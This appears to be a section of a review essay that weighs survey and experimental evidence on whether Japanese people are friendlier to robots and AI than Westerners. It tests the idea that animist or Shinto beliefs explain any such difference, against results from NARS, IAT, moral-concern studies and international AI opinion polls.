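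| University recruits | Number | Interaction | Social influence | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 1.45 | 2.40 | 3.38 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 3.02 |
| Japan | 54 | 2.04 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Netherlands | 28 | 2.10 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| China | 20 | 2.22 | 2.71 | 3.23 |
| Germany | 68 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.49 |
| Mexico | 16 | 4.27 | 3.47 | 2.54 |

Without the Aibo fans, the Japanese lead over the Germans shrinks from 0.35 to 0.21 points on interaction and from 0.31 to 0.08 on social influence. The Japanese students are the third least negative on interaction and the third most negative on the other two measures. The Americans are the friendliest group overall but the most uneasy about robots and emotion. The groups are small and these differences were not tested separately, but the Japanese students seem neither fonder of robots than the other groups nor more afraid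 of them.

The two studies may not be independent. The later study's university recruits included 54 Japanese, 28 Dutch and 20 Chinese people. These numbers are so close to those in the 2005 study that many of the same people probably took part in both.

In both papers, Bartneck and colleagues suggest that the Japanese are wary of robots because they see more of them and so know their shortcomings. Their data offer little support for this explanation, since forum members who had played with an Aibo were less negative about robots than those who had not.

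### Japan and the United States

MacDorman and colleagues emailed random samples of academics at Indiana University and Osaka University; 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. About half of the Americans were men, compared with 95 percent of the Japanese, so the fairest comparison is between the men.

When asked directly, the Japanese men were slightly more favorable to robots than the American men. On a scale from −3 (strongly preferring people) to +3 (strongly preferring robots), the Japanese averaged −1.76 and the Americans −2.23. On a scale of warmth from −5 to +5, the Japanese rated robots 0.94 and the Americans rated them 0.42, while both groups rated people about 1.2. The Japanese rated robots as neither safe nor threatening, and the Americans rated them as slightly threatening. These differences are statistically significant, but the Japanese academics still clearly preferred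 people.

On the pleasantness IAT, men in both countries had a D of 0.40 in favour of humans. On the weapons test, both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, but the association was weaker among the Japanese men, at 0.15 compared with 0.23 among the Americans. MacDorman and colleagues point out that the United States has put more money into military robots and Japan more into social ones. If that explains the difference, the Americans' stronger association partly reflected their knowledge of what their country's robots were for.

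Ishiguro builds his androids at Osaka University, so its staff are hardly typical even of Japanese academics. On a count of encounters with robots that went up to 25, the Japanese men averaged 11.8 and the American men 7.0. In both countries, people with more encounters were very slightly more inclined to prefer robots to people. But people who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them than people with some familiarity did. Exposure therefore has no simple effect that could explain the national difference.

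Kamide and Arai (2017), in *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan*, found the opposite among people with no professional link to robots. A survey company recruited 180 Americans and 180 Japanese, mostly aged around 30 and living in or near large cities. All of them saw photographs of the same robot and read that it had taught itself to communicate with people. Some also read that it had become curious, humble or friendly, and others that it had become aggressive, hard-hearted or rude. All participants rated the robot from 1 to 7.

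The Americans were more comfortable with the robot, averaging about 4.0 compared with 3.4 in Japan. They also expected it to perform better and be easier to control. The two countries did not differ significantly on peace of mind, which covered feelings such as unease around the robot. The gap in comfort was largest for the robot with six good qualities, including friendliness and politeness, which Americans rated 4.39 and the Japanese 3.19. This is some evidence against the thesis, because a polite and friendly robot is much more like Astro Boy than a welding arm is. However, only 30 people in each country read that version, and they were judging a description rather than a physical robot.

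A third comparison did not find one country friendlier to robots than the others. Kureha describes a 2008 study in which Nomura and colleagues asked students in Japan, South Korea and the United States about the robots they imagined. The Koreans and Americans had both positive and negative images of robots, while the Japanese had no very strong images of either kind. Such indifference would be consistent with robots being familiar in Japan, but it does not show that the Japanese welcome them.

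### Japan and Europe

Several of the European comparisons draw on the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan's theory of Western fear. He argued that Westerners define themselves partly by what they create, so making a humanlike machine feels like a transgression, as it does in *Frankenstein*. He thought Japan had no such taboo. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues, in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, tested this by asking 335 people in Britain and Japan, in open questions, how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread.

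The answers went against Kaplan's view. Among the British, 51.5 percent said nothing negative, compared with 29.4 percent of the Japanese. Worries about laziness, unemployment or what it means to be human came up in 37.8 percent of the Japanese answers and 13.1 percent of the British ones. But the Japanese also mentioned specific benefits more often, so they may just have had more to say. When asked what humanoids should not do, 71 percent of the British who answered named tasks that need human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, while most of the Japanese who answered named other things, such as crime and war. A British respondent could therefore accept humanoids in general and still object to their caring for people.

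Three of the same researchers, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, later surveyed 100 people in Britain and 100 in Japan. The survey took place in early 2014, and half the people in each country were in their twenties and half in their fifties. All of them had always lived in the country where they were born. This time the researchers used the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, which they had built from the comments of both British and Japanese people. The British had clearly stronger negative feelings about humanoid robots than the Japanese, although young British people also expected more of the robots than young Japanese people did.

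The results may have changed because the participants were different. Most of the British participants in the earlier survey came through acquaintances of volunteers in robot experiments, who probably liked robots more than average. For the later survey, a company recruited participants in both countries, so I would trust that survey's comparison more if its scoring were not somewhat odd.

One of the nine statements used to calculate the negative score is that developers should compensate accident victims, and someone fond of robots could easily agree with that.

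The same survey included three statements about whether developing humanoid robots is blasphemous or belongs to a science that humans should not study. British and Japanese respondents did not differ significantly in how much they agreed, although the British should have agreed more if Christianity made Westerners recoil from artificial people. Religious commitment was not associated with feelings about humanoids in either country. However, the researchers measured commitment with a single question. Britain is also not very devout, so the results might be different in a more religious place such as Texas.

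Diana and colleagues combined the NARS with the IAT in two online experiments with Dutch and Japanese participants. They recruited 669 people but could analyse only 320. They excluded 210 of the 389 Japanese participants and 60 of the 280 Dutch because of incomplete data, and the Japanese who finished may have been those more interested in the subject.

In the first experiment, with younger people, the Japanese had a lower NARS total than the Dutch (38.0 compared with 43.6), and the clearest difference was on emotion. In the second, with mostly middle-aged people, the clear difference was on interaction, where the Japanese scored 11.7 and the Dutch 14.2 on a scale from 6 to 30. The Japanese were thus less negative about robots in both experiments. Neither difference matches the 2005 study, in which the Japanese were more worried than the Dutch about robots' influence on society.

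On the Implicit Association Test (IAT), Dutch and Japanese participants both slightly preferred humans to robots, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. Dutch participants who objected to robots on the questionnaire also tended to prefer humans on the IAT, but the two measures were unrelated among Japanese participants. Diana and colleagues suggest that some Japanese participants may have given the answers they thought were expected of people from a robot-friendly country. They also suggest that participants may have pictured one kind of robot while filling in the questionnaire and then seen another kind on the screen.

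Two other comparisons did not find more positive attitudes to robots in Japan. According to Kureha, *Cultural Differences in Perception and Attitude towards Robots* (Haring, Mougenot and colleagues, 2014) found Japanese and European students about equally positive. *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024), a diploma thesis from Vienna, found that Japanese participants felt more discomfort than Austrians with a robot called SOTA.

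### The results side by side

*Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022), added in the table below, reports tests of how people react as robots become more human in body and mind.

| Study | People compared | Measure | Result for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2005 | 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch, 19 Chinese in the Netherlands | NARS | More worried about social influence |
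| Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | 467 people from seven countries, half from Aibo forums | NARS | Friendlier than China, Germany and Mexico on interaction, level with the US |
| Nomura's 2008 study, in Kureha | Students in Japan, South Korea and the US | Questionnaire on images of robots | Weaker images, good and bad |
| MacDorman and colleagues | 237 Japanese and 479 American academics | Ratings and IAT | Slightly friendlier ratings, equal on pleasantness, weaker link with weapons |
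| Syrdal and colleagues | 205 Japanese, 130 British | Open questions | More negative comments |
| Haring and colleagues | Japanese and European students | Questionnaire | About the same |
| Nomura and colleagues, 2015 | 100 Japanese, 100 British | Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire | Less negative about humanoids |
| Kamide and Arai | 180 Japanese, 180 Americans | Ratings of a described robot | Less comfortable |
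| Diana and colleagues | 162 Japanese, 158 Dutch | NARS and IAT | Friendlier on one part of the NARS each time, equal on the IAT |
| Castelo and Sarvary | Japanese and Americans | Comfort as robots become more humanlike | No fall in comfort, unlike in the US |
| Kanya | Japanese and Austrians | Discomfort with one robot | More discomfort |

Counting the rows for and against would be a mistake, because the studies differ greatly in quality and some share participants or authors. For example, *Perceived ANSHIN for Anthropomorphized Robots Compared among U.S., China, and Japan*, by Arai, Kamide and colleagues, probably reused the answers from Kamide and Arai and added 48 Chinese participants. Both studies compared 180 Americans with 180 Japanese using six scenarios.

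Okuno's Buddhist version of the thesis implies that Chinese and Korean participants should resemble the Japanese, but the few results from other Asian countries do not support it. The Chinese in the 2007 study were about as negative as the Germans about interacting with robots, and the Koreans in the 2008 study had images of robots closer to those of the Americans than to those of the Japanese. Diana and colleagues also cite research in which the Japanese were more positive than the Koreans. A difference between Japan and its neighbours would fit a Shinto explanation better, provided that Japan also differed from the West.

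### People who answer robot surveys

None of these samples represents a whole country. Students, academics, Aibo fans and members of online panels are easy to reach, and they are younger, better educated or more interested in technology than most people. This bias often differs between countries, which makes it a more serious problem for comparisons. The Japanese participants in MacDorman's study worked at a leading centre of robotics, and many of the British participants in the first Frankenstein survey knew someone who had volunteered for a robot experiment. Each bias is large enough to produce the national difference reported in that study.

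Sex and age can have the same effect. In the 2007 study, women were less worried than men about robots' influence on society, so the balance of men and women in each country's sample affects its average. In Diana's first experiment, the Dutch averaged 20 years of age and the Japanese 26. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but that is a poor substitute for recruiting comparable groups.

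Nearly all the results also date from before ordinary people could hold a long conversation with a machine. Bartneck and colleagues warned in 2007 that their findings might be only a snapshot. People who now talk to a chatbot every day may picture a robot very differently than students did in 2005.

### Which robot they had in mind

The word "robot" can mean a factory arm, a toy dog or an android with silicone skin. The NARS does not normally specify the type of robot, so national averages may differ because people are imagining different machines. Some of the academics MacDorman studied told him they had first thought of the mechanisms in their own laboratories, which are fun to program but do not inspire affection. People who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them, perhaps because they were thinking of characters from films.

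When Bartneck and colleagues asked 230 Aibo fans on a forum what robots reminded them of, 188 said machines, 25 said animals and 17 said humans. Those who thought of animals were less worried about robots' influence on society than those who thought of machines. If Japanese respondents more often think of Astro Boy and Americans more often think of the Terminator, a survey will reflect that difference in popular fiction, even if both groups would react the same way to the same robot.

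Asking about a particular robot avoids some of this confusion. MacDorman and colleagues summarise research in which Shibata and colleagues showed Paro, a furry robot seal, to people in five countries. British and Italian participants were concerned with whether anyone needed it, while Japanese participants commented on how it looked and felt. The Japanese response is more promising for sales, though people can enjoy stroking Paro and still decide not to buy it.

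### Translation and the middle of the scale

Bartneck and colleagues had the NARS translated into six languages, then had the results translated back to catch mistakes. This process doesn't correct for the choice of statements. The scale was based on Japanese people's comments, so it lists worries that Japanese people have, and they may recognise those worries more readily than Germans or Mexicans do. Syrdal and colleagues warn that NARS scores may not be comparable across cultures for this reason. Even an accurate translation could therefore make Japanese people look more negative than they are.

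Japanese respondents also tend to choose the middle of a rating scale more often than Americans do. How this affects a comparison depends on where the other country's average lies. In the 2007 study, every group except the Mexicans averaged well below the middle of the scale on interaction, so a tendency to choose the middle, 3, would have made the Japanese look less friendly to robots than they were. In MacDorman's study, both groups of men preferred people to robots, so a tendency to answer near the middle, zero, would have made the Japanese look friendlier than they were.

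Some of the differences can't come from a habit of answering cautiously, near the middle of the scale. In Kamide and Arai's study, the average American comfort score was almost exactly at the midpoint and the Japanese average was below it. The Japanese academics' ratings of warmth towards robots were also further from the midpoint than the Americans' were. But cautious answering would produce weak images of robots like those in the 2008 study, so these may reflect how Japanese students fill in questionnaires more than how they feel.

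A tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content could also affect the results. In the 2014 survey, young Japanese people who expected more of humanoid robots also had stronger negative feelings about them. They may have been both excited and worried, as many people are about AI, or some may have agreed with most statements. Among the older British participants, those with high expectations had fewer negative feelings, as one would normally expect.

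### Do the Japanese prefer humanoids?

The most specific pattern of greater Japanese acceptance concerns humanoid robots. Kureha reports that Haring and colleagues found a stronger preference for humanoids among the Japanese. In the 2014 survey, Japanese respondents were less negative about humanoids than British respondents were. Castelo and Sarvary found that Americans became less comfortable as a robot became more humanlike, while the Japanese did not.

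The American reaction resembles the uncanny valley, Masahiro Mori's idea that robots become more appealing as they become more humanlike, until they are almost convincing and suddenly seem eerie. But in an earlier study by Bartneck, which Kamide and Arai discuss, Americans liked robots slightly more as they became more humanlike, while the Japanese liked them less. Bartneck suggested that the uncanny valley was a Japanese phenomenon. Diana and colleagues found no consistent difference between countries in how people reacted to humanlike and machine-like robots.

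Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as humanlike. Humanoids include both metal robots with a head and two arms and androids with hair and skin, but a person could easily like one and find the other disturbing. Researchers have used both under similar names. The preference for humanoids may hold for robots that look like Astro Boy or ASIMO but not for Ishiguro's android copy of himself.

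Kureha makes a more basic objection. The animism thesis applies to things in general, so it doesn't explain why the Japanese would favour humanoid robots. A special liking for humanoids suggests the influence of comics and television instead, or of something that puts Europeans off artificial people. Kureha suggests this might be Christianity, but the British participants' answers about blasphemy give that idea little support.

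### How large is the difference?

The differences in Japan's favour are mostly small. Among the men in MacDorman's study, the gaps were about 5 percent of the scale for warmth and 8 percent for preference. In Diana's experiments, the two clearest gaps were about 17 percent for emotion and 11 percent for interaction. But in Kamide and Arai's study, the Americans scored higher by similar margins, 10 percent of the scale on comfort and 16 percent on expected performance.

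The strongest result for Japan is in the 2014 survey, where nationality accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in negative feelings towards humanoids. If one picked a British and a Japanese participant at random, the Briton would be the more negative about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten if there were no national difference. The gap is noticeable, but many Japanese people still dislike humanoids more than many British people do, and the result covers only one kind of robot.

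On the Implicit Association Test (IAT), Japanese participants preferred humans to robots about as much as American and Dutch participants did. Their weaker association between robots and weapons amounted to 0.08 on a scale where 0.15 counts as slight. If Shinto or Buddhism makes people friendlier to robots, the effect is too small or too uneven to appear reliably in these studies. Anyone who argues for such an effect would also have to explain why Americans with neither tradition are sometimes friendlier to robots.

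## Whether belief in spirits changes how people treat robots

For the animism thesis to be right, belief in spirits has to be what makes people friendlier to robots. A few researchers have asked about belief as well as attitudes, and some of them checked whether people who see a spirit, life or mind in objects treat machines better than others do.

### Do the Japanese see more spirits in things?

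Kureha reports two surveys of students, both of which found more belief in Japan. Kiyo Yamagata (1999) asked Japanese, British and Irish students whether living and non-living things alike have life or a spirit. Yuko Takahashi (2020) asked Japanese and American students whether a soul can dwell in things. Kureha gives no percentages and assumes that the students were thinking of manufactured goods as well as rocks and mountains. This assumption is reasonable, but a student could answer yes to Yamagata's question while thinking of a mountain and have no view about telephones. Kureha rejects most of the animism thesis but accepts that this part has some support.

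In one of Castelo and Sarvary's online experiments, 201 Americans and 202 Japanese rated how far robots have a soul, on an 11-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The Japanese averaged 2.93 and the Americans 0.71, both nearer to "not at all". The gap was much smaller when they rated how far robots have a mind, with averages of 2.97 for the Japanese and 2.25 for the Americans. Many Americans probably think of a soul as something God gives to humans, so some of the difference in the soul ratings may come from how the two groups understand the word.

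A much larger survey, *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023), found almost no difference between 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese. Participants said, for example, whether a handmade object seems to acquire part of its maker's soul, whether they name their belongings, and how much they thought a television set experiences emotions. The two countries' average scores were 0.02 standard deviations apart.

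The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. Ikari and colleagues left out a set of questions about divinity in nature because it was too close to Shinto, so they may not have measured the beliefs on which the Japanese stand out. They also combined a scale of animism with one of anthropomorphism, which is attributing human qualities to things that are not human. Someone who thinks a cheetah has emotions gets a higher combined score, although that belief is not animism by any usual definition.

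Other work suggests that any difference is not unique to Japan. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* summarises a 2025 study by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, in which Japanese adults scored higher than Americans on animism, but Chinese adults scored higher still. *Imagining Others’ Minds*, an article on children's role play, mentions a study in which adults in China and India anthropomorphised more than Americans did. The Chinese results fit Okuno's East Asian version of the thesis better than a Shinto one, but the result from India, where most people are Hindu, fits neither version.

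### Reflexes and professed beliefs

People everywhere react to some machines as if they were alive. Kureha cites a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel of moving shapes that viewers take for living things, and research by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass (1996), who found that people treat computers much as they treat other people. In 2015, the American company Boston Dynamics released a video of its staff kicking a robot dog to show how well it kept its balance. Some viewers condemned the kicking as cruel.

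A viewer can wince when someone kicks a robot and still say, when asked, that the robot feels nothing. People in Japan and the West could therefore share this reflex and still differ in what they believe about robots. A Japanese owner who talks to a robot dog may also be acting on a reflex that American owners share.

Explicit statements can also be hard to interpret. The Japanese researchers who cited animism to MacDorman and colleagues without professing it personally seemed closer to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist who doesn't believe in spirits could look like an animist by saying in a survey that robots may be conscious.

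### A worked example with two countries

One country can be both more animist and friendlier to robots than another without animism being the reason. Suppose researchers question 100 people in each of two countries. In country A, 60 people believe that objects can have spirits and 50 like robots. In country B, 20 believe it and 30 like robots. These totals could arise whether or not believers in each country are more likely than non-believers to like robots.

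| People who like robots | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| **If belief makes no difference** | | |
| Believers | 30 of 60 | 6 of 20 |
| Non-believers | 20 of 40 | 24 of 80 |
| **If belief matters** | | |
| Believers | 42 of 60 | 14 of 20 |
| Non-believers | 8 of 40 | 16 of 80 |
| **Total either way** | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In the upper half of the table, believers and non-believers in the same country like robots equally often, so something other than belief, such as cartoons, must make country A friendlier to robots. In the lower half, 70 percent of believers like robots in both countries and only 20 percent of non-believers do, so country A is friendlier because it has more believers. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only each country's total. They have to compare believers with non-believers within each country.

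A mediation analysis estimates how much of the gap between the countries is due to belief. It multiplies the difference in belief between the countries by the difference that belief makes within them. In the lower half of the table, country A has 40 percentage points more believers, and believers are 50 points more likely to like robots. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.2, or 20 points, which is the whole gap. In the upper half, belief makes no difference within the countries, so the estimate is zero.

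Even a strong link within a country between belief in spirits and fondness for robots doesn't prove that the belief came first. People who are fond of a robot may begin to see a spirit in it, or a vivid imagination may produce both the fondness and the belief. But the absence of a link would seriously weaken the animist thesis.

### Is it wrong to shoot at a robot?

Ikari and colleagues did examine the question within each country. They showed participants pictures of three humanoid robots and described 13 scenes of mistreatment. In one, somebody keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. In another, somebody tells a robot that it is too ugly to stand at an entrance. Participants rated each scene from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable).

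The Japanese participants objected more than the Americans, by 0.54 standard deviations. If one picked one participant from each country at random, the Japanese one would object more strongly about 65 times in 100. This is a moderate difference, and the sample was far larger than in most studies of attitudes to robots. But the Japanese were no more animist than the Americans on this survey's measure, so greater animism can't explain the difference, no matter how strongly such beliefs affect people's objections.

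Within Japan, though, the more animist participants did object more. An increase of one standard deviation in animism was associated with an increase of 0.19 in moral concern for robots, after the researchers adjusted for empathy, age, sex, education and experience with robots. In the United States, the association was slightly negative, at −0.07. Ikari and colleagues suggest that Americans who draw a sharp line between humans and machines are uncomfortable when a robot seems to cross it.

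Some participants may simply have agreed with most of what they read, which could explain the American result. Americans who scored high on animism also tended to agree that humans are superior to other species, and to report more contact with robots. It is odd for the same people to believe both that objects have souls and that humans are superior. However, the survey company had removed participants who answered too fast or failed an attention check.

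The researchers also measured religious belief. In Japan, people who believed more in God, spirits and an afterlife were considerably more animist, with a path coefficient of 0.56 in a supplementary analysis, compared with 0.05 in the United States. Animism was linked to moral concern for robots, with a coefficient of 0.20. Multiplying the 0.56 by 0.20 gives an indirect link of about 0.11 between supernatural belief and concern for robots. This is the kind of link the thesis describes, but it is weak. The researchers left the analysis out of the main text because they had no hypothesis about which beliefs cause the others.

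How often Japanese participants visited temples, shrines and churches was almost unrelated to their moral concern for robots. Three-quarters of them said they were not religious, and 2 percent named Shinto as their religion. People visit shrines for many reasons, including sightseeing, so the number of visits is a poor measure of devotion. Still, if Shinto practice taught kindness to machines, frequent visitors would probably have shown at least slightly more concern for robots.

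The survey gives more support to the thesis's claims about the West. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, the view that humans are the most important beings, and the more anthropocentric among them objected less to mistreating robots (−0.22). More religious Americans were also more anthropocentric. Ikari and colleagues call anthropocentrism the main driver of the national difference, but that seems too strong, since multiplying 0.34 by 0.22 gives about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the gap.

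Moral concern also differs somewhat from a friendly attitude. Someone could object to leaving a robot out in the rain because that would waste a good machine. The researchers did not ask about mistreating people, so the Japanese participants may have been stricter about bad behaviour in general.

### Comfort with robots that seem alive

Castelo and Sarvary ran three online experiments with about 400 people each. Participants saw a picture of a robot and rated how creepy or unnerving they would find it. The researchers converted these ratings into a comfort score from 0 to 10. The pictured robots included Jibo and Kuri, home robots that look little like people, and Nadine, an android.

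| What participants saw | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| Photograph of a woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| Pepper, described as lacking emotional abilities | 6.78 | 5.02 |
| Pepper, described as having them | 5.86 | 5.64 |

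The Japanese participants were clearly more comfortable than the Americans only with the most humanlike robots, and only in the second experiment. In that experiment, both groups became less comfortable as the robots became more humanlike, but the Japanese participants' comfort fell by about half as much. The Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with Jibo, and with Kuri in the first experiment. This pattern fits Kureha's objection that a belief about things in general doesn't explain a special liking for humanoids.

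In the second experiment, participants also rated how alive robots seemed on 5-point scales such as dead to alive and artificial to lifelike. Japanese ratings averaged 0.33 points higher, and each extra point was associated with 0.69 points more comfort. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.23 points of comfort. A gap of 0.77 points between the countries remained after the researchers controlled for these ratings and several other factors, so seeing robots as alive might explain about a quarter of the difference. Castelo and Sarvary did not run a formal mediation test, and they acknowledge that scores on this scale correlate strongly with how much people like a robot. The scale may therefore not distinguish well between an animist attitude and a friendly one.

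In the third experiment, people who had read about the emotional Pepper were more comfortable with it if they saw robots as more alive. The correlation was 0.32 in Japan and 0.16 in the United States. Combined ratings of mind, soul and consciousness correlated more weakly with comfort, at 0.25 and 0.08. With only about 100 people from each country, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance. The link also appears outside Japan. At the Taoist temple in Singapore, visitors who saw more mind in robots found the robot preacher less inferior to the human one.

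### Friendly conversation with a chatbot

Folk and colleagues tested mediation formally, using chatbots instead of robots. They began with 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent. Both groups expected to enjoy a warm conversation with a friend more than one with a chatbot, but the gap was much larger among the students of European descent (2.85 standard deviations versus 1.60).

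Animism could not explain the East Asian students' greater interest in chatbots, because the two groups did not differ in animism. The East Asian students did anthropomorphise more, but that did not significantly account for the difference in interest. The researchers found a significant indirect effect only when they singled out one question, on whether the average robot has consciousness, and that effect accounted for about a tenth of the difference.

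They then questioned 360 adults in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China, using a new eight-item scale of how far people anthropomorphise technology. This time they registered their predictions in advance. Both Asian groups scored higher than the Americans, which partly accounted for why they expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more. The result held when the researchers added exposure to technology, general anthropomorphism and animism to the analysis. Animism was a significant mediator in only some versions of the analysis.

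This is the best statistical evidence that seeing a mind in machines helps explain why Japanese people are more open to them. But participants only imagined a conversation, a limit PsyPost also notes, and they gave all their answers in one sitting, so liking chatbots could have led them to see minds in them. Japanese participants were also less enthusiastic on other measures. When participants read about someone else's bond with a chatbot, the Japanese and Americans did not differ reliably in how much worse they rated it than a bond between two people. Chinese participants were more approving than either group, which a specifically Japanese tradition can't explain.

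### Cheating a machine for money

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) observed what people did when they could make money by exploiting a machine, rather than asking them in a questionnaire. They compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each person played one game, once, against either a human or an AI.

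In the trust game, the first player can stop at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The points were worth real money, and a Japanese player who betrayed the other earned 60 yen more than by sharing.

Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75 percent of Americans were fair to a human but only 34 percent were fair to an AI. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 percent. The Japanese drop was not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 100 players, so there could well be a modest real drop. In a prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose at the same moment, Americans cooperated less with an AI (36 percent) than with a human (49 percent), while the Japanese cooperated about equally with both (42 and 41 percent).

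Among players who had exploited a cooperative AI, the Japanese reported more guilt than the Americans, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. They were also angrier and more disappointed, and less happy about winning.

These results make it harder to dismiss the Japanese difference as politeness on questionnaires. They don't show that animism caused it, because Karpus and colleagues did not report measuring whether players thought the AI had a spirit or a mind. The researchers did ask players how religious they were, and the national difference in the trust game remained after they adjusted for this. That counts a little against a religious explanation, but many Japanese people who visit shrines and hold memorial rites say they are not religious. Players might also feel guilty about having acted greedily, whether the other player was a person or an AI.

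### The best case for the thesis

An advocate of the animist thesis could argue that the Japanese have learned a different response to spirits, even if they do not see more of them than Americans do. The needle rites, for example, teach that people should treat used objects with courtesy. An American who suspects that a machine is alive may have no such custom and may think of a horror film instead. If so, the two countries could be equally animist and still treat robots differently.

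Ikari and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. A rough calculation from their averages and slopes suggests that the gap in moral concern between Japanese and Americans grows with animism, from about 0.3 standard deviations among people one standard deviation below the average animism score to nearly 0.8 among people one standard deviation above it. The Pepper experiment adds some evidence about cause, because participants were randomly assigned to read that the robot had emotional abilities. The description raised comfort by 0.62 points in Japan, a borderline result, and lowered it by 0.92 in the United States. Participants' earlier fondness for robots is unlikely to explain these effects.

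Yet having emotions is not the same as having a spirit, and even the emotional Pepper was no more welcome in Japan than in America. The gap that depends on animism could also come from popular culture, since a child can learn from Astro Boy that a robot with feelings deserves kindness. Ikari and colleagues' data give little support to that explanation either. Japanese and American participants reported similar exposure to robots and robot stories, and in both countries people with more exposure objected slightly less to mistreating robots. But the questions covered current habits, including programming robots, so the answers are weak evidence about the influence of childhood cartoons.

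The link within Japan is also modest. Before any adjustment, the correlation between animism and moral concern was 0.24, or about 6 percent of the variation between people. Many animists must therefore be fairly indifferent to robots, and many people must object to hurting robots without seeing a spirit in them. Some people who do see a spirit in robots may have become fond of them first, as Ōi, the priest at the Aibo funerals, apparently did.

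## What the Japanese public thinks of AI

Most comparisons of attitudes to robots relied on students, academics and members of online panels. Pollsters have since asked larger and often more representative samples about AI. If the Japanese are generally ready to welcome machines, as the animism thesis implies, these polls should show some sign of it, even though AI now means a chatbot to most people, and a chatbot has no body.

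### Excitement and worry

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that almost as many people say AI excites them as say it makes them nervous, and many say both. People in Asia and Latin America are generally more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, reports that Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic. These include mostly Muslim Indonesia, the mostly Catholic Philippines and Buddhist Thailand, so no single religion can explain their optimism.

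*AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 essay from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, discusses Ipsos's 2024 survey, which included about 1,000 people in Japan. They were very pessimistic about AI, much like people in several Western countries and unlike the Chinese or, on some questions, the South Koreans. They had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society in the next three to five years, though Japanese respondents had been even more pessimistic in 2022. Ipsos reports that opinions worldwide have changed little since 2023, so Japanese opinion is probably similar now.

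For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked nationally representative samples, reached by telephone in Japan, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them mainly excited, mainly concerned or equally both. No more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited, so Japan's lack of enthusiasm is not unusual. Only 16 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned. About half of adults in Japan had heard a lot about AI, roughly the same share as in Germany, France and the United States, so Japanese pessimism doesn't come from never having heard of AI.

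### Trust, benefits and risks

The most detailed comparison comes from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed a little over 1,000 adults online in each of 47 countries. Each person answered questions about one of four kinds of AI, chosen at random, none of which was a robot: generative AI, AI that helps doctors, AI that helps managers choose staff, or AI in general.

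| Measure | Japan | United States | Germany | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least every few months | 50% | 53% | 51% | 61% | 89% |
| Trust in AI (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Acceptance of AI (1–5) | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benefits of AI (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Risks of AI (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Benefits outweigh risks (1–7) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
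| Current laws are adequate (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Own knowledge of AI (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Only Finland had a lower trust score than Japan, which was level with Germany and France. The Japanese also saw fewer benefits than people in most countries. Yet they saw as little risk as the Chinese, and less than people in any of the other 45 countries. On whether the benefits outweigh the risks, they averaged 4.0, the middle of the scale, while the Americans leaned slightly towards the risks. People hostile to AI would presumably have reported more risk.

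Japan scored lowest of all 47 countries for knowledge of AI. Its average of 2.0 means that people felt they understood AI "to a small extent". *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), an earlier survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, found that the Japanese expressed the least interest in learning about AI.

Japanese attitudes toward AI have also become more negative in some ways. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024. Willingness to rely on AI fell in Japan from 4.0 to 3.3 on a 7-point scale, the largest drop among those countries. Average worry in Japan rose from 2.8 to 3.1, close to the American score of 3.0 and the German score of 3.2. In China it fell from 2.6 to 2.4.

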